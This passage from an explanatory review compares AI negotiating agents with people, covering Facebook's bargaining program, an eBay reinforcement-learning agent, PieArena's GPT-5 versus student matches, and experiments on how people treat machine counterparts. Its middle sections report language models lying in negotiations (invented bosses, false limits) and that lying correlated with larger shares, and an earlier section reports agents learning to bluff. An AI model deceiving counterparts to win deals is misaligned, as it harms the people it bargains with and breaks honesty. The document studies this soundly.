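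Lewis and colleagues do not state how many conversations with people went into each average, so the lead of 0.4 points could be noise. When they collected the original conversations, they paid workers 15 cents each, plus 5 cents for a maximum score. If they paid the same in the tests, a worker lost almost nothing by refusing an unfair deal. People might tolerate more stubbornness from a seller when they are buying a car.

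The paper is best known for reporting that its program learned to bluff. In one conversation, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the program and the other items were worth nothing. It offered the person the ball and asked for everything else, including four books. When the person refused, it gave up the books and kept the hats, scoring the maximum 10 points. Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases like this and concluded that their agents had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to.

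"Deceive" may be a strong word for asking for too much and then backing down, which people often do when they bargain. The person in this example also did quite well, with 6 points, and no other division would have given the two a higher total. But the example shows that training for a high score can produce a tactic that no developer asked for, even in a program that is not a very good negotiator.

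### Learning to bargain from eBay

*Optimal Bargaining on eBay using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Green and Plunkett, 2020) uses real commercial negotiations instead of a laboratory game. On eBay's "Best Offer" listings, the seller sets a list price and a buyer can offer less. The other side then has 48 hours to accept, reject or counter, and each side can make up to three offers (NBER, *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*). So the rules fix nearly everything except how much each side is willing to pay or accept.

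Green and Plunkett first described this bargaining as a Markov decision process, in which a player observes the current situation, chooses an action, and moves to a new situation that depends only on the previous one and the action. For a seller on eBay, the situation includes the listing's features and the offers so far. The seller can accept, reject, or name a price, and the reward comes at the end if there is a sale.

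A program can learn to solve such a problem by trial and error, or reinforcement learning. AlphaZero learned chess this way, by playing millions of games against itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Green and Plunkett, 2023) explains why that would not work for bargaining. In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, and a strategy that holds up against a perfect opponent is safe against anyone. In bargaining, both sides lose if they fail to agree, so a strategy that suits one opponent can be terrible against another. To do well against people, the program had to practice against something that behaved like people.

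The learning program could not practice on eBay itself, because it would have had to make millions of offers. Green and Plunkett instead trained a neural network to predict when buyers will arrive, what they will offer and how sellers will respond, using a huge set of past eBay negotiations that Backus and colleagues had assembled for their own study. The learning program then bargained millions of times in a couple of days, as the buyer in some runs and the seller in others, with the network simulating the other side.

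The resulting agent bought more items than human buyers did, at lower prices, and sold more items than human sellers did, at higher prices. Green and Plunkett (2023) call the improvement meaningful but don't quantify it. Improving both price and number of sales is still notable, since a seller who raises prices normally loses some sales.

Much of the gain came from simple tactics. *The Science of the Deal* (2022) reports that, as a buyer, the agent started lower than people and bargained for longer. This should be effective against sellers who tend to meet an offer halfway. As a seller, the agent rejected most first offers, especially generous ones. A human seller who lists an item at $100 may happily accept an opening offer of $90. But such an offer suggests that the buyer would pay more, and buyers often paid the full price after a refusal.

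These gains were measured against simulated people, and results against real people could be very different. Lewis and colleagues' program scored almost twice as much as its simulated opponent but only slightly more than real people. Green and Plunkett's simulation is probably better, because they fitted it to decisions that people made with their own money, including decisions to walk away. But the data record only whether an offer came with a message, not what the message was. A polite note and an insulting one are recorded the same way, although people may respond to them very differently.

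A learning program is also likely to find situations where a simulation is wrong. No one on eBay offers $0, so the network can't learn from the data that a seller would refuse. A program that tried it in training might find that the simulated seller sometimes accepted, and would then learn to offer $0. Green and Plunkett prevented this by allowing only offers that are common in the data. The restriction keeps the simulation fairly reliable, but it also prevents the program from discovering tactics that people rarely use.

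No simulation fitted to past behavior can show how people would respond once such agents became common. The trick of refusing generous offers works because buyers make them in good faith. If many sellers used it, buyers would learn to open lower, and the advantage would shrink or disappear. Buyers who feel badly treated can also complain or avoid that seller later, which a model of single negotiations leaves out. Developers who have since trained language models to haggle against simulated counterparts face much the same problems.

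### Which games machines had won by 2022

Before 2022, the evidence that programs outperform people was strongest in fast markets with one price and no conversation. A second laboratory replicated IBM's result, though only against amateurs, and the programs owed some of their advantage to speed. Programs also did better than the average person at one-shot offers, where they could learn from many earlier responses and didn't have to converse. Results were mixed for negotiations over several issues. QOAgent did better than people, AutONA only matched them after adjustment, and the Guessing Heuristic agent did worse.

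Machines had not overtaken people at negotiating in free conversation. Facebook's program could get a larger share of the deals it completed, but it failed to reach agreement too often to come out ahead overall. Its sentences were mostly fluent, so language was only part of the problem. The program had learned how an easygoing simulated person would respond to pressure, and real people responded differently. In 2022, Meta's Cicero combined conversation with planning in Diplomacy, the game Diplomat had played decades earlier, but it too was built for a single game.

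None of these programs transferred easily to a new task. The eBay agent was not built to bargain over hats and balls, and AutONA's developers expected it to need new settings in a different environment. A firm that wanted a program for its supplier contracts would have needed its own data on how suppliers bargain, or a designer to specify in advance what kinds of supplier the program might face. For most negotiations, nobody had done either, so there was no program to compare with a person.

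## Experiments comparing language models with people

Researchers can give a general language model the same pages they give a student, with the role, the score sheet and the BATNA, and it can start bargaining without data on how suppliers bargain or a list of opponent types. This makes language models much easier to compare with people than the older programs were.

Some researchers have people bargain with people and models bargain with copies of themselves, then compare the results. Others have a person negotiate against a model, and only this design shows which of the two gets the better deal when they face each other.

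### GPT-5 against business students

For PieArena, Zhu and colleagues ran two sets of matches between students at an elite American business school and GPT-5, using OpenAI's August 2025 version. The matches took place at the end of negotiation courses, so the students had a semester of training.

In the price exercise, a student played the seller of a small property and GPT-5 played the buyer, with reservation values $200,000 apart. The students negotiated through a web chat during the last lecture, some against the plain model and others against the model with scaffolding. Of 89 sessions, 82 ended in a deal. Zhu and colleagues then drew a random sample of 68 deals, balanced by which side spoke first and by whether the model had scaffolding.

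| GPT-5's setup | Deals | Students' average gain | GPT-5's average gain | GPT-5's pie share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 34 | $83,721 | $116,279 | 58.1% |
| With scaffolding | 34 | $75,176 | $124,824 | 62.4% |
| Both | 68 | $79,449 | $120,551 | 60.3% |

GPT-5 outperformed people both with and without scaffolding. If the two were equally good, a gap as large as the one without scaffolding would occur less than 2% of the time. The extra four points with scaffolding could easily be due to chance.

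The averages leave out the seven sessions that failed. Counting those as zero would lower GPT-5's average to roughly 56% of the pie and the students' to 37%, so GPT-5 would still be ahead. GPT-5 therefore got more than the students without driving many of them away, which Facebook's program had not managed in 2017.

The bigger problem is that GPT-5 was always the buyer, so nobody knows what a student would have claimed in its place. If buyers usually get 60% in this exercise, GPT-5 did no better than a student would have.

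Roles can matter that much. Zhu and colleagues also had 13 models bargain with one another, and estimated their skill from their pie shares with this formula:

expected share = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂ + f + r))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two models' skills, f is the effect of who speaks first, and r is the advantage that one role has over the other. In a price negotiation between a homeowner and a contractor, r was 0.477 for models without scaffolding. Two equally skilled models would therefore split the available value about 62 to 38 because of their roles alone. GPT-5's lead in skill over Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, was slightly less than r, at 0.460.

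Other results suggest that GPT-5 is good at claiming value. Every model played both sides of the homeowner's negotiation equally often, and GPT-5 took 63% of the pie on average. The next best, Grok 4.1 Fast from xAI, took 56%. The role is unlikely to explain all of GPT-5's lead over the students, but there is no way to tell how much it does explain.

The students also had limited reason to bargain for a better price. They received course credit and personal feedback, wrote about the negotiation for an assignment, and could win $200 in a lottery if they completed a sale at any price. Zhu and colleagues cite a 1999 review of 74 experiments by Camerer and Hogarth, which found that the size of financial incentives made no substantial difference to average behavior in bargaining. That finding is a fair response to the complaint that the stakes were low, but it doesn't address the effect of rewarding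 students for making a deal regardless of its price.

The students knew they were facing a machine, and people may bargain differently when they know this. Fu and colleagues set out to test that possibility. The students also came from a single school. Zhu and colleagues point to a 2011 study by Herbst and Schwarz, in which professional negotiators did not significantly outperform students with some training, though this does not show that the two groups perform equally well.

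### The job exercise

The same caution applies to PieArena's other match, in which a recruiter and a candidate negotiated seven issues, including salary, start date and location. The students negotiated at home after the last lecture, always against GPT-5 with scaffolding, and were coached just beforehand on how to trade across issues. They reached a deal in 51 of 55 sessions. Zhu and colleagues analyzed 40 of those deals, with students as the recruiter in half and the candidate in the other half.

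The students averaged 28,388 points and GPT-5 averaged 22,682. The students' share of the pie was 53.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 44.5% to 62.9%. The difference is not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a modest win for GPT-5 to a heavy loss.

The sample was too small to establish whether the two sides differ. The paper's power calculation, converted into shares of the pie, implies that 40 deals give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true split is about 64 to 36 or wider. The experiment could easily have missed a lead as large as GPT-5's in the price exercise. Zhu and colleagues also calculate that the data are about three times as likely if the two sides are equal as if they differ, which is moderate evidence of equality. In their appendix they claim only "no evidence of a medium-or-larger difference."

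The students did better with several issues to trade than in the price exercise, but other differences could each explain the improvement. They had fresh coaching, more time and a turn in both roles. Because they worked at home, some may also have had help, perhaps from another language model.

The abstract of the paper's current version says that GPT-5 "matches or exceeds this human baseline in our evaluation settings", a milder claim than in an earlier version. The milder wording fits the data better, because the evidence for "exceeds" comes from one exercise with fixed roles and the evidence for "matches" comes from 40 deals.

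### Pairs of people and pairs of models

Zhu and colleagues tested value creation with a different job offer. Students negotiated with each other, and each model negotiated with a copy of itself. The 23 pairs of students had an average efficiency of 0.874, so they missed about an eighth of the possible gains.

GPT-5 pairs averaged 0.960. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 also did significantly better than the students. But six of the 13 models did significantly worse, including Claude Opus 4.5, a leading Anthropic model from November 2025, whose pairs averaged 0.800. Its scores varied very little between deals, so its pairs probably missed much the same trade each time.

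Scaffolding mostly helped the models that had done badly. With it, no model did significantly worse than the students, and five did significantly better. Zhu and colleagues also tested the scaffolding's two parts on 12 of the models. Tracking the state of the talks alone significantly improved three models, and adding a planning step raised that to six. GPT-5 gained almost nothing because it was already close to the maximum.

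However, these averages cover only completed deals, and some models completed fewer with scaffolding. The table shows the averages with failed talks counted as zero. Each model had 20 attempts in each setup.

| Model | Plain: deals | Plain: average in deals | Plain: failures as zero | Scaffolded: deals | Scaffolded: average in deals | Scaffolded: failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 19 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
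| Gemini 3 Pro | 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 18 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Grok 4 | 18 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 18 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 18 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Grok 3 | 19 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 15 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 12 | 0.86 | 0.52 |

By this measure, scaffolding made Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 worse, because they found better deals but closed far fewer. All 23 pairs of students reported deal terms. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stayed clearly ahead of the students without scaffolding, and only GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did with it.

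Some of the failures may be clerical, because the two copies have to write out matching terms. A firm would still have a problem if its agent and its supplier's agent recorded different contracts.

A model can be good at claiming value even if it is poor at creating it. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 created less value than pairs of students, but when different models met in multi-issue exercises without scaffolding, Claude Opus 4.5 took 59% of the pie on average, more than any other model. GPT-5 took 56%.

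### How often the models lied

Zhu and colleagues also counted lies in the negotiations between models. They had GPT-5 judge each transcript, giving it both sides' private instructions. It flagged invented facts, such as orders from a nonexistent boss, and false statements about the speaker's own limits or the rules of the exercise. Vague lines such as "budget is tight" did not count as lies.

Without scaffolding, Gemini 3 Pro told about 40 lies per 100 messages, compared with 34 for GPT-5.2, 32 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 23 for GPT-5 and 11 for Grok 4. Most models lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 23 lies per 100 messages in the multi-issue exercises to 50 in the price-only exercise, and OpenAI's o4-mini went from 6 to 47. Zhu and colleagues suggest that negotiators who discuss only price have few arguments to make except claims that the other side can't check.

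Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the deal's value. Across 3,270 multi-issue deals, telling one more lie per message than the opponent was associated with a share about 3.2 percentage points larger. In a negotiation with six messages from each side, that difference amounts to six extra lies, and a single extra lie would be associated with a gain of about half a point.

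The analysis controls for differences between models, so the link between lying and better results doesn't arise just because some models both lie more and bargain better. But it is still only a correlation. A model that bargains aggressively in a given session may lie more and demand more without the lies improving its result. The estimate also excludes the price haggle, where lying was more common and may have helped more or less.

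GPT-5, at least, doesn't seem to depend on lying. In the price haggle, it told 29 lies per 100 messages without scaffolding and 13 with it, but its share of the pie fell only from 63% to 60%. Its opponents also had scaffolding, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lying less.

The lie counts are rough. Two human annotators scored 96 transcripts, and their counts correlated at 0.64. GPT-5's counts correlated at 0.755 with the annotators' average, the highest of eight models that Zhu and colleagues tried as judges. The ranking of models is more reliable, because it barely changed when the researchers removed every score a judge had given to a model from its own developer.

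Another judge, GPT-5.2, rated how suitable each negotiator would be for repeat business. Within a deal, the lower-rated side tended to take more of the pie, about 1.8 percentage points more for a typical gap in ratings. In a one-off exercise, a bad reputation can't hurt a negotiator in later deals, and no court can void the contract over a false statement. PieArena doesn't report how often the students lied, so it can't show whether models lie more than people do.

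### Trading colored chips

Groups of people and groups of models can reach the same total in quite different ways. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recruited 216 people online to play a trading game in groups of three.

Each player starts with ten chips of each color. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player also has a private value for every other color, drawn at random from between 10 cents and $1, so most groups have something to gain by trading. On each turn, one player offers some chips of one color for some chips of another, and the other two accept or refuse at the same time. If both accept, the game picks one of them at random to make the trade. The game ends after nine offers, three from each player, and the players can't talk. Each person played two games and received their gain from one game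 in cash, plus a $4 fee.

Qian and colleagues then replayed all 144 games from the same starting positions, with groups of language models and with groups of copies of a custom program. The main models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, both date from May 2024. Each group consisted only of people or only of one kind of machine.

The table shows each group's total gain as a percentage of the largest possible gain, averaged over the games. In the "two-step" versions, the model drafted several offers and then chose among them.

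| Players | Two colors | Three colors | Four colors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, two-step | 68% | 64% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, two-step | 45% | 43% | 33% |
| Custom Bayesian program | 74% | 80% | 73% |

GPT-4o's results were statistically indistinguishable from people's, except that the two-step version did better when there were three colors. The Bayesian program did significantly better than people when there were three or four colors, but not when there were two. Players can't be expected to reach 100% of the maximum, because Qian and colleagues calculated it with full knowledge of every player's private values.

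### How the Bayesian program chooses an offer

The program starts by treating every possible value of the other players' chips as equally likely. Then, like IBM's GD program, it picks the offer that maximizes its own gain multiplied by the chance of acceptance.

Suppose the program values blue chips at 90 cents and wants ten of them in exchange for green chips. If it offers nine green chips, worth $4.50, a player who values blue at less than 45 cents would gain by accepting. Each of the two other players has about a 39% chance of valuing blue that low, so the chance that at least one accepts is about 63%.

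| Green chips offered for ten blue | Chance that someone accepts | Program's gain if so | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | $6.00 | $2.37 |
| 8 | 56% | $5.00 | $2.78 |
| 9 | 63% | $4.50 | $2.82 |
| 10 | 69% | $4.00 | $2.77 |

Of these, nine is the best offer. If both players refuse, the program rules out values below 45 cents for both and recalculates with the rest. If one accepts, the program rules out the higher values for that player. Its estimates of the other players' values therefore become more accurate with every offer, whoever makes it.

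The program assumes that the others will accept any trade that leaves them slightly better off. Copies of the program do, so the assumption was always correct in this experiment. People often refuse small gains, as they did when the theory called for an 84–16 split. A player who valued blue at 44 cents would gain only ten cents from the nine-chip offer, while the program gained $4.50. If people turned down offers like that, the program would overestimate how much they valued blue. Its lead over people shows that its copies create more value trading with one another than people do, and Qian and colleagues doubt that its approach would carry over to real negotiations.

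### The same total from different trades

GPT-4o and people reached similar totals, but GPT-4o offered much more generous terms. In the three-color game, a successful offer earned its proposer an average of $1.21 for people, $0.44 for GPT-4o, and $3.17 for the Bayesian program. People typically gave one chip for each chip they received, while GPT-4o gave 1.6 and the Bayesian program gave 0.9.

This kind of generosity doesn't show up in a group's total gain. Suppose a blue chip is worth 20 cents to its owner and 90 cents to a buyer, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to both. Trading the blue chip for green chips produces a total gain of 70 cents, whatever the price. If the buyer pays one green chip, the owner gains 30 cents and the buyer gains 40. If the buyer pays an average of 1.6 green chips, the owner gains 60 cents and the buyer gains only 10.

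GPT-4o's generosity did not put it at a disadvantage because the other two players were also GPT-4o, and each got back on the others' turns what it gave away on its own. Qian and colleagues warn that more aggressive counterparts could exploit this generosity, although their experiment never put GPT-4o against a different kind of player.

Both language models proposed a fair number of trades that would have lost them money, although they were instructed to make as much money as possible and to propose only trades with a positive value for themselves. GPT-4o also tended to trade chips away early and then have too few when a better offer came along.

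Qian and colleagues interpret people's one-for-one trades as a sign of fairness, and some participants wrote that they had tried to be fair. But swapping equal numbers of chips isn't an equal exchange when the chips are worth different amounts. One-for-one is also the easiest trade to work out. People reported about the same mental effort with four colors as with two, which suggests many relied on a simple rule.

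Final scores also don't show how negotiators reached a deal. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues compare how people and four language models make concessions. They fit a curve to each series of offers and measure how sudden the concessions are and how rigidly the negotiator holds a position. Two negotiators who both settle at $70 could differ widely on these measures, and one who held out until the final round took a greater risk of ending with nothing.

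### Supply-chain negotiations

Reusing an earlier experiment's human results is cheaper than recruiting new participants. *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour*, an article from Mecalux, which sells warehouse systems, describes a study that reused the results of a 2021 experiment by Davis and Hyndman. In that experiment, a retailer and a supplier negotiated a wholesale price and an order quantity without knowing how much customers would buy. The researchers had language models play both sides and compared them with the human players on price, quantity, efficiency and the supplier's share of the profit.

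The article's headline describes the results as human-like, but this is a vendor's account and deserves less weight than the experiments above. Human-like results also don't show that a model bargains better than people, because if people order too little or fail to agree, a human-like model will do the same. Reusing published results is also risky, because the original paper may be in the training data of a model trained after 2021.

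Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compare models with theory rather than with people. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations between a buyer who had private information about demand and a seller who didn't. The benchmark is an equilibrium in which each side plays as well as it can, given what it can infer from the other's moves. The instructions gave the models the payoff formulas and probabilities but didn't specify which contract to offer or how to revise their beliefs.

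The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time, compared with about 92% in the students' sessions with GPT-5, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. A higher agreement rate is also not always better, because some contracts lose money, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* recommends an automatic profit check for weaker models. Comparing a model with equilibrium doesn't show how it would do against people, who often failed to reach deals with earlier agents that played equilibrium strategies.

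### Which models these results describe

None of these experiments had people bargain with a model newer than GPT-5, which was sixteen months old by December 2026. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were two and a half years old by then. The evidence is mixed on whether later models would do better against people.

Language models have clearly improved at arithmetic. In PieArena's multi-issue exercises, each model had to calculate the final deal's value to its own side. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, was right about 5% of the time, and GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time. Grok 3 scored 15% and Grok 4 scored 94%. The earlier models could discuss a package fluently but usually miscalculated its value, even though a much simpler program could have computed it.

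Across the same 3,270 deals that Zhu and colleagues used to study lying, the side with more accurate arithmetic did not get a larger share of the pie. GPT-5.2, released four months after GPT-5, had perfectly accurate arithmetic but took 51% of the pie in the price negotiation, compared with GPT-5's 63%. In the multi-issue exercises, it took 50%, compared with GPT-5's 56%.

Model size may matter more than release date. Qian and colleagues also tested two smaller models from 2025, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the chip game, and both did worse than people and the older GPT-4o. About 90% of the smaller models' offers were to swap one chip for one chip, which rarely lost them money or gained them much.

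The 13 models in PieArena were also far from typical of those on the market. Zhu and colleagues started with 326, of which 232 ran reliably enough to test. They first gave these the land sale in which no deal is possible, and 83 agreed to a deal at least once in six attempts. Of the 149 that always walked away, only 20 then completed six job negotiations in which they always reached a deal, broke no rules and left both sides better off than their BATNAs. A firm picking a model at random from the original list would most likely have got one that couldn't reliably finish the exercise.

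## How people bargain when the other side is a machine

PieArena's students knew that GPT-5 was a machine. If people give away more to a machine than to a person, GPT-5's lead in the price exercise overstates its skill, and if they give away less, the lead understates it. To find out which is true, researchers have to compare how people treat human and machine opponents in the same game.

### The Osaka experiment

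Fu and colleagues made this comparison at the University of Osaka in March 2026, with 78 participants, most of whom regularly used ChatGPT. Each participant played ten rounds of the three-stage 84–16 game with randomly drawn roles, and earned a fee of 500 yen plus 40 yen per point in one randomly chosen round.

People in the first group bargained with each other. The second group bargained with GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model than PieArena's GPT-5, and knew that the model's points would not affect anyone's pay. The third group also faced GPT-5.4, but each participant had a 50% chance of being paid what an AI agent had earned against someone else, instead of their own earnings. Taking points from the agent could therefore cost another participant money. Fu and colleagues left participants to infer this from the payment rule.

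The model's instructions explained the rules and its role but gave no advice on strategy. In the table, an unfair offer is any offer below 50 points.

| | Human opponent | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, earnings may go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Games | 130 | 260 | 260 |
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits among people's 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
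| Unfair opening offers that people accepted | 85.3% of 102 | 86.0% of 129 | 97.6% of 126 |
| Games settled at the first stage | 88.5% | 85.4% | 90.8% |
| Games with no deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Person's average payoff as first proposer | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Person's average payoff as first responder | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

People offered about 3.5 points more to a person than to GPT-5.4, and were much more likely to offer a person an even split. As responders, they accepted unfair offers from people and from the model at almost the same rate. But they refused far fewer of the model's offers in the group where its earnings could go to another participant. That group also reached agreement significantly earlier than the other AI group. Timing did not differ significantly between human and AI opponents.

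GPT-5.4 opened by offering 40 points in 253 of the 260 games in which it proposed first. When nobody stood to benefit from its earnings, people accepted 86% of its opening offers, which gave it an average of about 52 points, not counting later stages. When somebody might benefit, people accepted 98%, and the average rose to about 58. The model and its instructions were the same and its offers hardly changed, so the extra six points came from people accepting more often.

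### Why people softened only as responders

Fu and colleagues suggest that the two roles bring out concern for others differently. A first proposer in this game already has a strong position and loses less from delay than the responder, which may outweigh a mild concern for a stranger's pay. A responder who refuses an unfair offer may directly take money from another participant, so the consequence is harder to ignore.

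The payment rule makes the responders' change more striking. Their own earnings counted only half the time, so refusing an offer out of spite cost them less on average than in the other groups, yet they did it less often. For proposers, the manipulation may have been too weak. Most participants understood the rule, but many said it had not affected their decisions much.

People's lower offers to GPT-5.4 may also have been a sensible response to how it played. In separate tests, Fu and colleagues gave the model every possible offer 100 times. It accepted 62% of offers of 30 points and 98% of offers of 38 points, and people's average offer to it was almost exactly 38. Anyone who noticed this over ten rounds had a reason to offer less, whatever they thought of machines. Opening offers fell by about a point per round across the experiment, and the gap between human and AI opponents was statistically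 significant in the last five rounds but not in the first five.

After refusing an offer, the model also made more generous counteroffers than people did. It gave the other side an average of 58 or 59 points, close to the theoretical recommendation of 60, while people offered an average of 27 points to a human and 19 to the model. Among games that went past the first stage, 11 of the 15 between people ended with no deal, compared with 5 of the 38 against an AI with no human beneficiary. These differences help explain why people who proposed first did better against the model than against each other.

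Like the students in the older experiments, though, GPT-5.4 turned down offers worth more than what it then asked for. It refused more than a third of offers of 30 points, even though its usual counteroffer left it with 40 points, worth only 16 after the delay.

The groups were small, and one person's ten decisions are not independent observations. The two main differences, in offers and in acceptance, remained significant when Fu and colleagues allowed for this. But because the machine differed from a human opponent in both identity and behavior, the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

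### People labeled as AI

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) isolated the effect of labelling an opponent as AI by changing only the label. They had 2,234 people in the United States bargain online in groups of three. Every player was a person, but the screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", and no one knew their own label. At the end, only 9% said they had doubted that the players labelled "AI" were real AI systems.

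Each group of three divided 12 points in each of ten rounds, without talking. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third, or all three could agree. A point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of each round, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes.

In groups with both labels, players labeled AI earned an average of 72.5 pence per round, about 18% less than the 87.9 pence earned by players labeled human. They also received opening offers that were lower by about 0.73 points, or 6% of the pie. People made all the decisions and the computer assigned the labels, so the label probably explains these gaps, rather than a difference in bargaining skill.

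Part of the loss came from exclusion from deals, which cannot happen in a negotiation between two parties. Players labeled AI took part in 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for those labeled human. But Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of the gap to smaller payoffs in the deals that included them. Even when all three players agreed, the AI label reduced a player's payoff by about 12 pence per round.

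The label mostly affected how the money was divided. Groups in which everyone was labeled AI averaged 76.8 pence per player, only about 5% less than all-human groups. A person labeled AI did much worse when the other players were labeled human than when everyone was labeled AI.

These results make it more likely that people in Osaka offered GPT-5.4 less partly because it was a machine, but they don't show why. People may care less about a machine's payoff or expect a machine to accept less, and either would lead to a lower offer.

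### Refusing a machine's offer

Evidence on how people respond to a machine's offers is less consistent. Much of it comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* describes earlier research in which responders often refused offers of less than 40% from a person, but refused significantly less often when they believed they were playing a computer.

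Borthakur, Diep and Plaks (2025), in *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts*, found the opposite in a game of 21 rounds. People were more likely to refuse an offer that shortchanged them if it came from an AI, and felt worse about it. They were more likely to refuse an offer that gave them more than their share if it came from a person, which suggests they were less willing to take advantage of a person.

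*Ultimatum bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, 2024) found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike. It made no difference whether the algorithm imitated people, was designed to maximize its gains or came without an explanation. But participants gave up more money when a person benefited from the algorithm's earnings, which fits the responders' behavior in Osaka. Hanaki worked on both experiments, so a replication by another team would be useful.

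People may object to the machine itself even when it represents a person. *For What It's Worth* (Erlei, Das and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 480 participants in which responders chose among a human proposer, a human with an AI adviser, and an autonomous AI that acted for a passive human. Most chose a human, and they demanded more money to make a deal with the autonomous AI. Even those who expected to earn most from the AI overwhelmingly avoided it.

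This reaction differs from the one Fu and colleagues measured, because the Osaka participants could not choose their opponents. An experiment that assigns everyone an opponent can't measure how many people would refuse to bargain with a machine. A supplier or shopper can often go elsewhere, so an agent that does well in the laboratory could still lose business.

However, some people defer to machines. Shen and Jin (2024), in *Bargaining with algorithms*, report five studies of negotiations involving consumers and businesses. People adjusted their counteroffers less when an algorithm made the offer, because they thought the algorithm was precise and well informed about the market. If a seller's software prices a bicycle at $100, a buyer who trusts that figure may bargain less hard than she would with a human seller. The effect was stronger among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds,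 and casting doubt on the AI's accuracy reduced it.

These were scenario studies, so they are weaker evidence about what people would do with their own money. But they test bargaining when an item's value can be uncertain. The Osaka participants knew they had 100 points to divide, while a buyer of a used bicycle may not know what it is worth and may treat the asking price as information.

Research on sales offers also suggests that people take bad news better from a machine. *Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek) found that consumers were more likely to buy, and were more satisfied, when a worse-than-expected offer came from an AI rather than a person. When the offer was better than expected, they responded more favorably to a person. In Osaka, people reported less anger and disappointment with GPT-5.4 than with human opponents, but they refused unfair offers from both about equally often.

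### Competitive and collaborative chatbots

How people respond also depends on the machine's manner. *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which participants played a supplier negotiating with a buyer, a ChatGPT-based chatbot instructed to be either competitive or collaborative. Business students took part in two of the experiments, and professional negotiators took part in the third, which ran online.

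Suppliers matched the competitive chatbot's language more closely than the collaborative one's, becoming more insistent and intimidating themselves, but they still gave it a larger price discount and better payment terms. Its negotiations also finished sooner. Suppliers trusted the collaborative chatbot more, were more satisfied with the outcome and were keener to deal with it again.

Herold and colleagues also varied whether the supplier was selling a non-critical item, which the buyer can easily replace, or a bottleneck item, which is hard to obtain elsewhere. They found no significant evidence that the type of item mattered. This is surprising, since a supplier of a bottleneck item should have more power to resist a demanding buyer. Perhaps suppliers did not use that power, or the simulation did not make it feel real to them.

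The buyer was always a chatbot, so these experiments can't show whether suppliers would have conceded as much to an equally tough person. They do show that changing the instructions alone can change a chatbot's results against people. The competitive chatbot did best on price, but a firm that buys from the same supplier every year might prefer the collaborative one. The suppliers only said they wanted to deal again, and nobody observed whether they would renew a contract.

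### How this affects contests between people and machines

People probably offer less when they know the other side is a machine. Their opening offers were lower by about 3.5% of the pie in Osaka and 6% in the experiment with labels. If PieArena's students also offered GPT-5 less because it was a machine, its 60% share slightly understates its skill.

The students could also have deferred to GPT-5's arguments about price, as people did to algorithms in Shen and Jin's studies, which would make GPT-5 look better than it was. That seems less likely to explain most of its lead, because the students knew their own limits and had just taken a negotiation course. But the two experiments on opening offers can't settle this, because neither allowed conversation.

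Machines may be at a further disadvantage in laboratory contests because no person benefits from what they win. In Osaka, refusals of unfair offers fell from 14% to 2% when another participant might gain. Commercial agents do bargain for a person or firm, but people may care less about a large retailer's profits than about another student's pay.

Simply telling people that an agent represents someone may not help. Godazgar and colleagues described AI players to some participants as independent agents and to others as acting for people who had delegated their decisions. The AI label cost 16.0 pence per round when the players were described as independent and 14.8 pence when they were described as acting for people. The difference was not significant, although the experiment could not quite rule out a modest benefit from mentioning the people represented.

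A firm that discloses that its agent is a machine may therefore get worse offers or lose some counterparts, which gives it a reason not to disclose this where the law allows. But when the agent names the price, disclosure could help the firm if customers assume that an algorithm knows what a product is worth. Shen and Jin's results suggest that customers would push back more if the notice also warned that the algorithm could be wrong.

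Godazgar and colleagues studied bargaining with people who posed as machines. The penalty they found showed little sign of shrinking over ten rounds with the same partners, so brief familiarity may not remove it. To measure how disclosure affects a real AI agent's results, researchers could have the same language model bargain with two groups and tell only one of them that it is a machine.

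## Negotiations between AI agents: tournaments and audits

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and participants react to the fact that they are negotiating with a machine as well as to its offers. Negotiations between AI agents avoid both problems. A thousand negotiations over a used chair between copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, cost less than a dollar in model fees.

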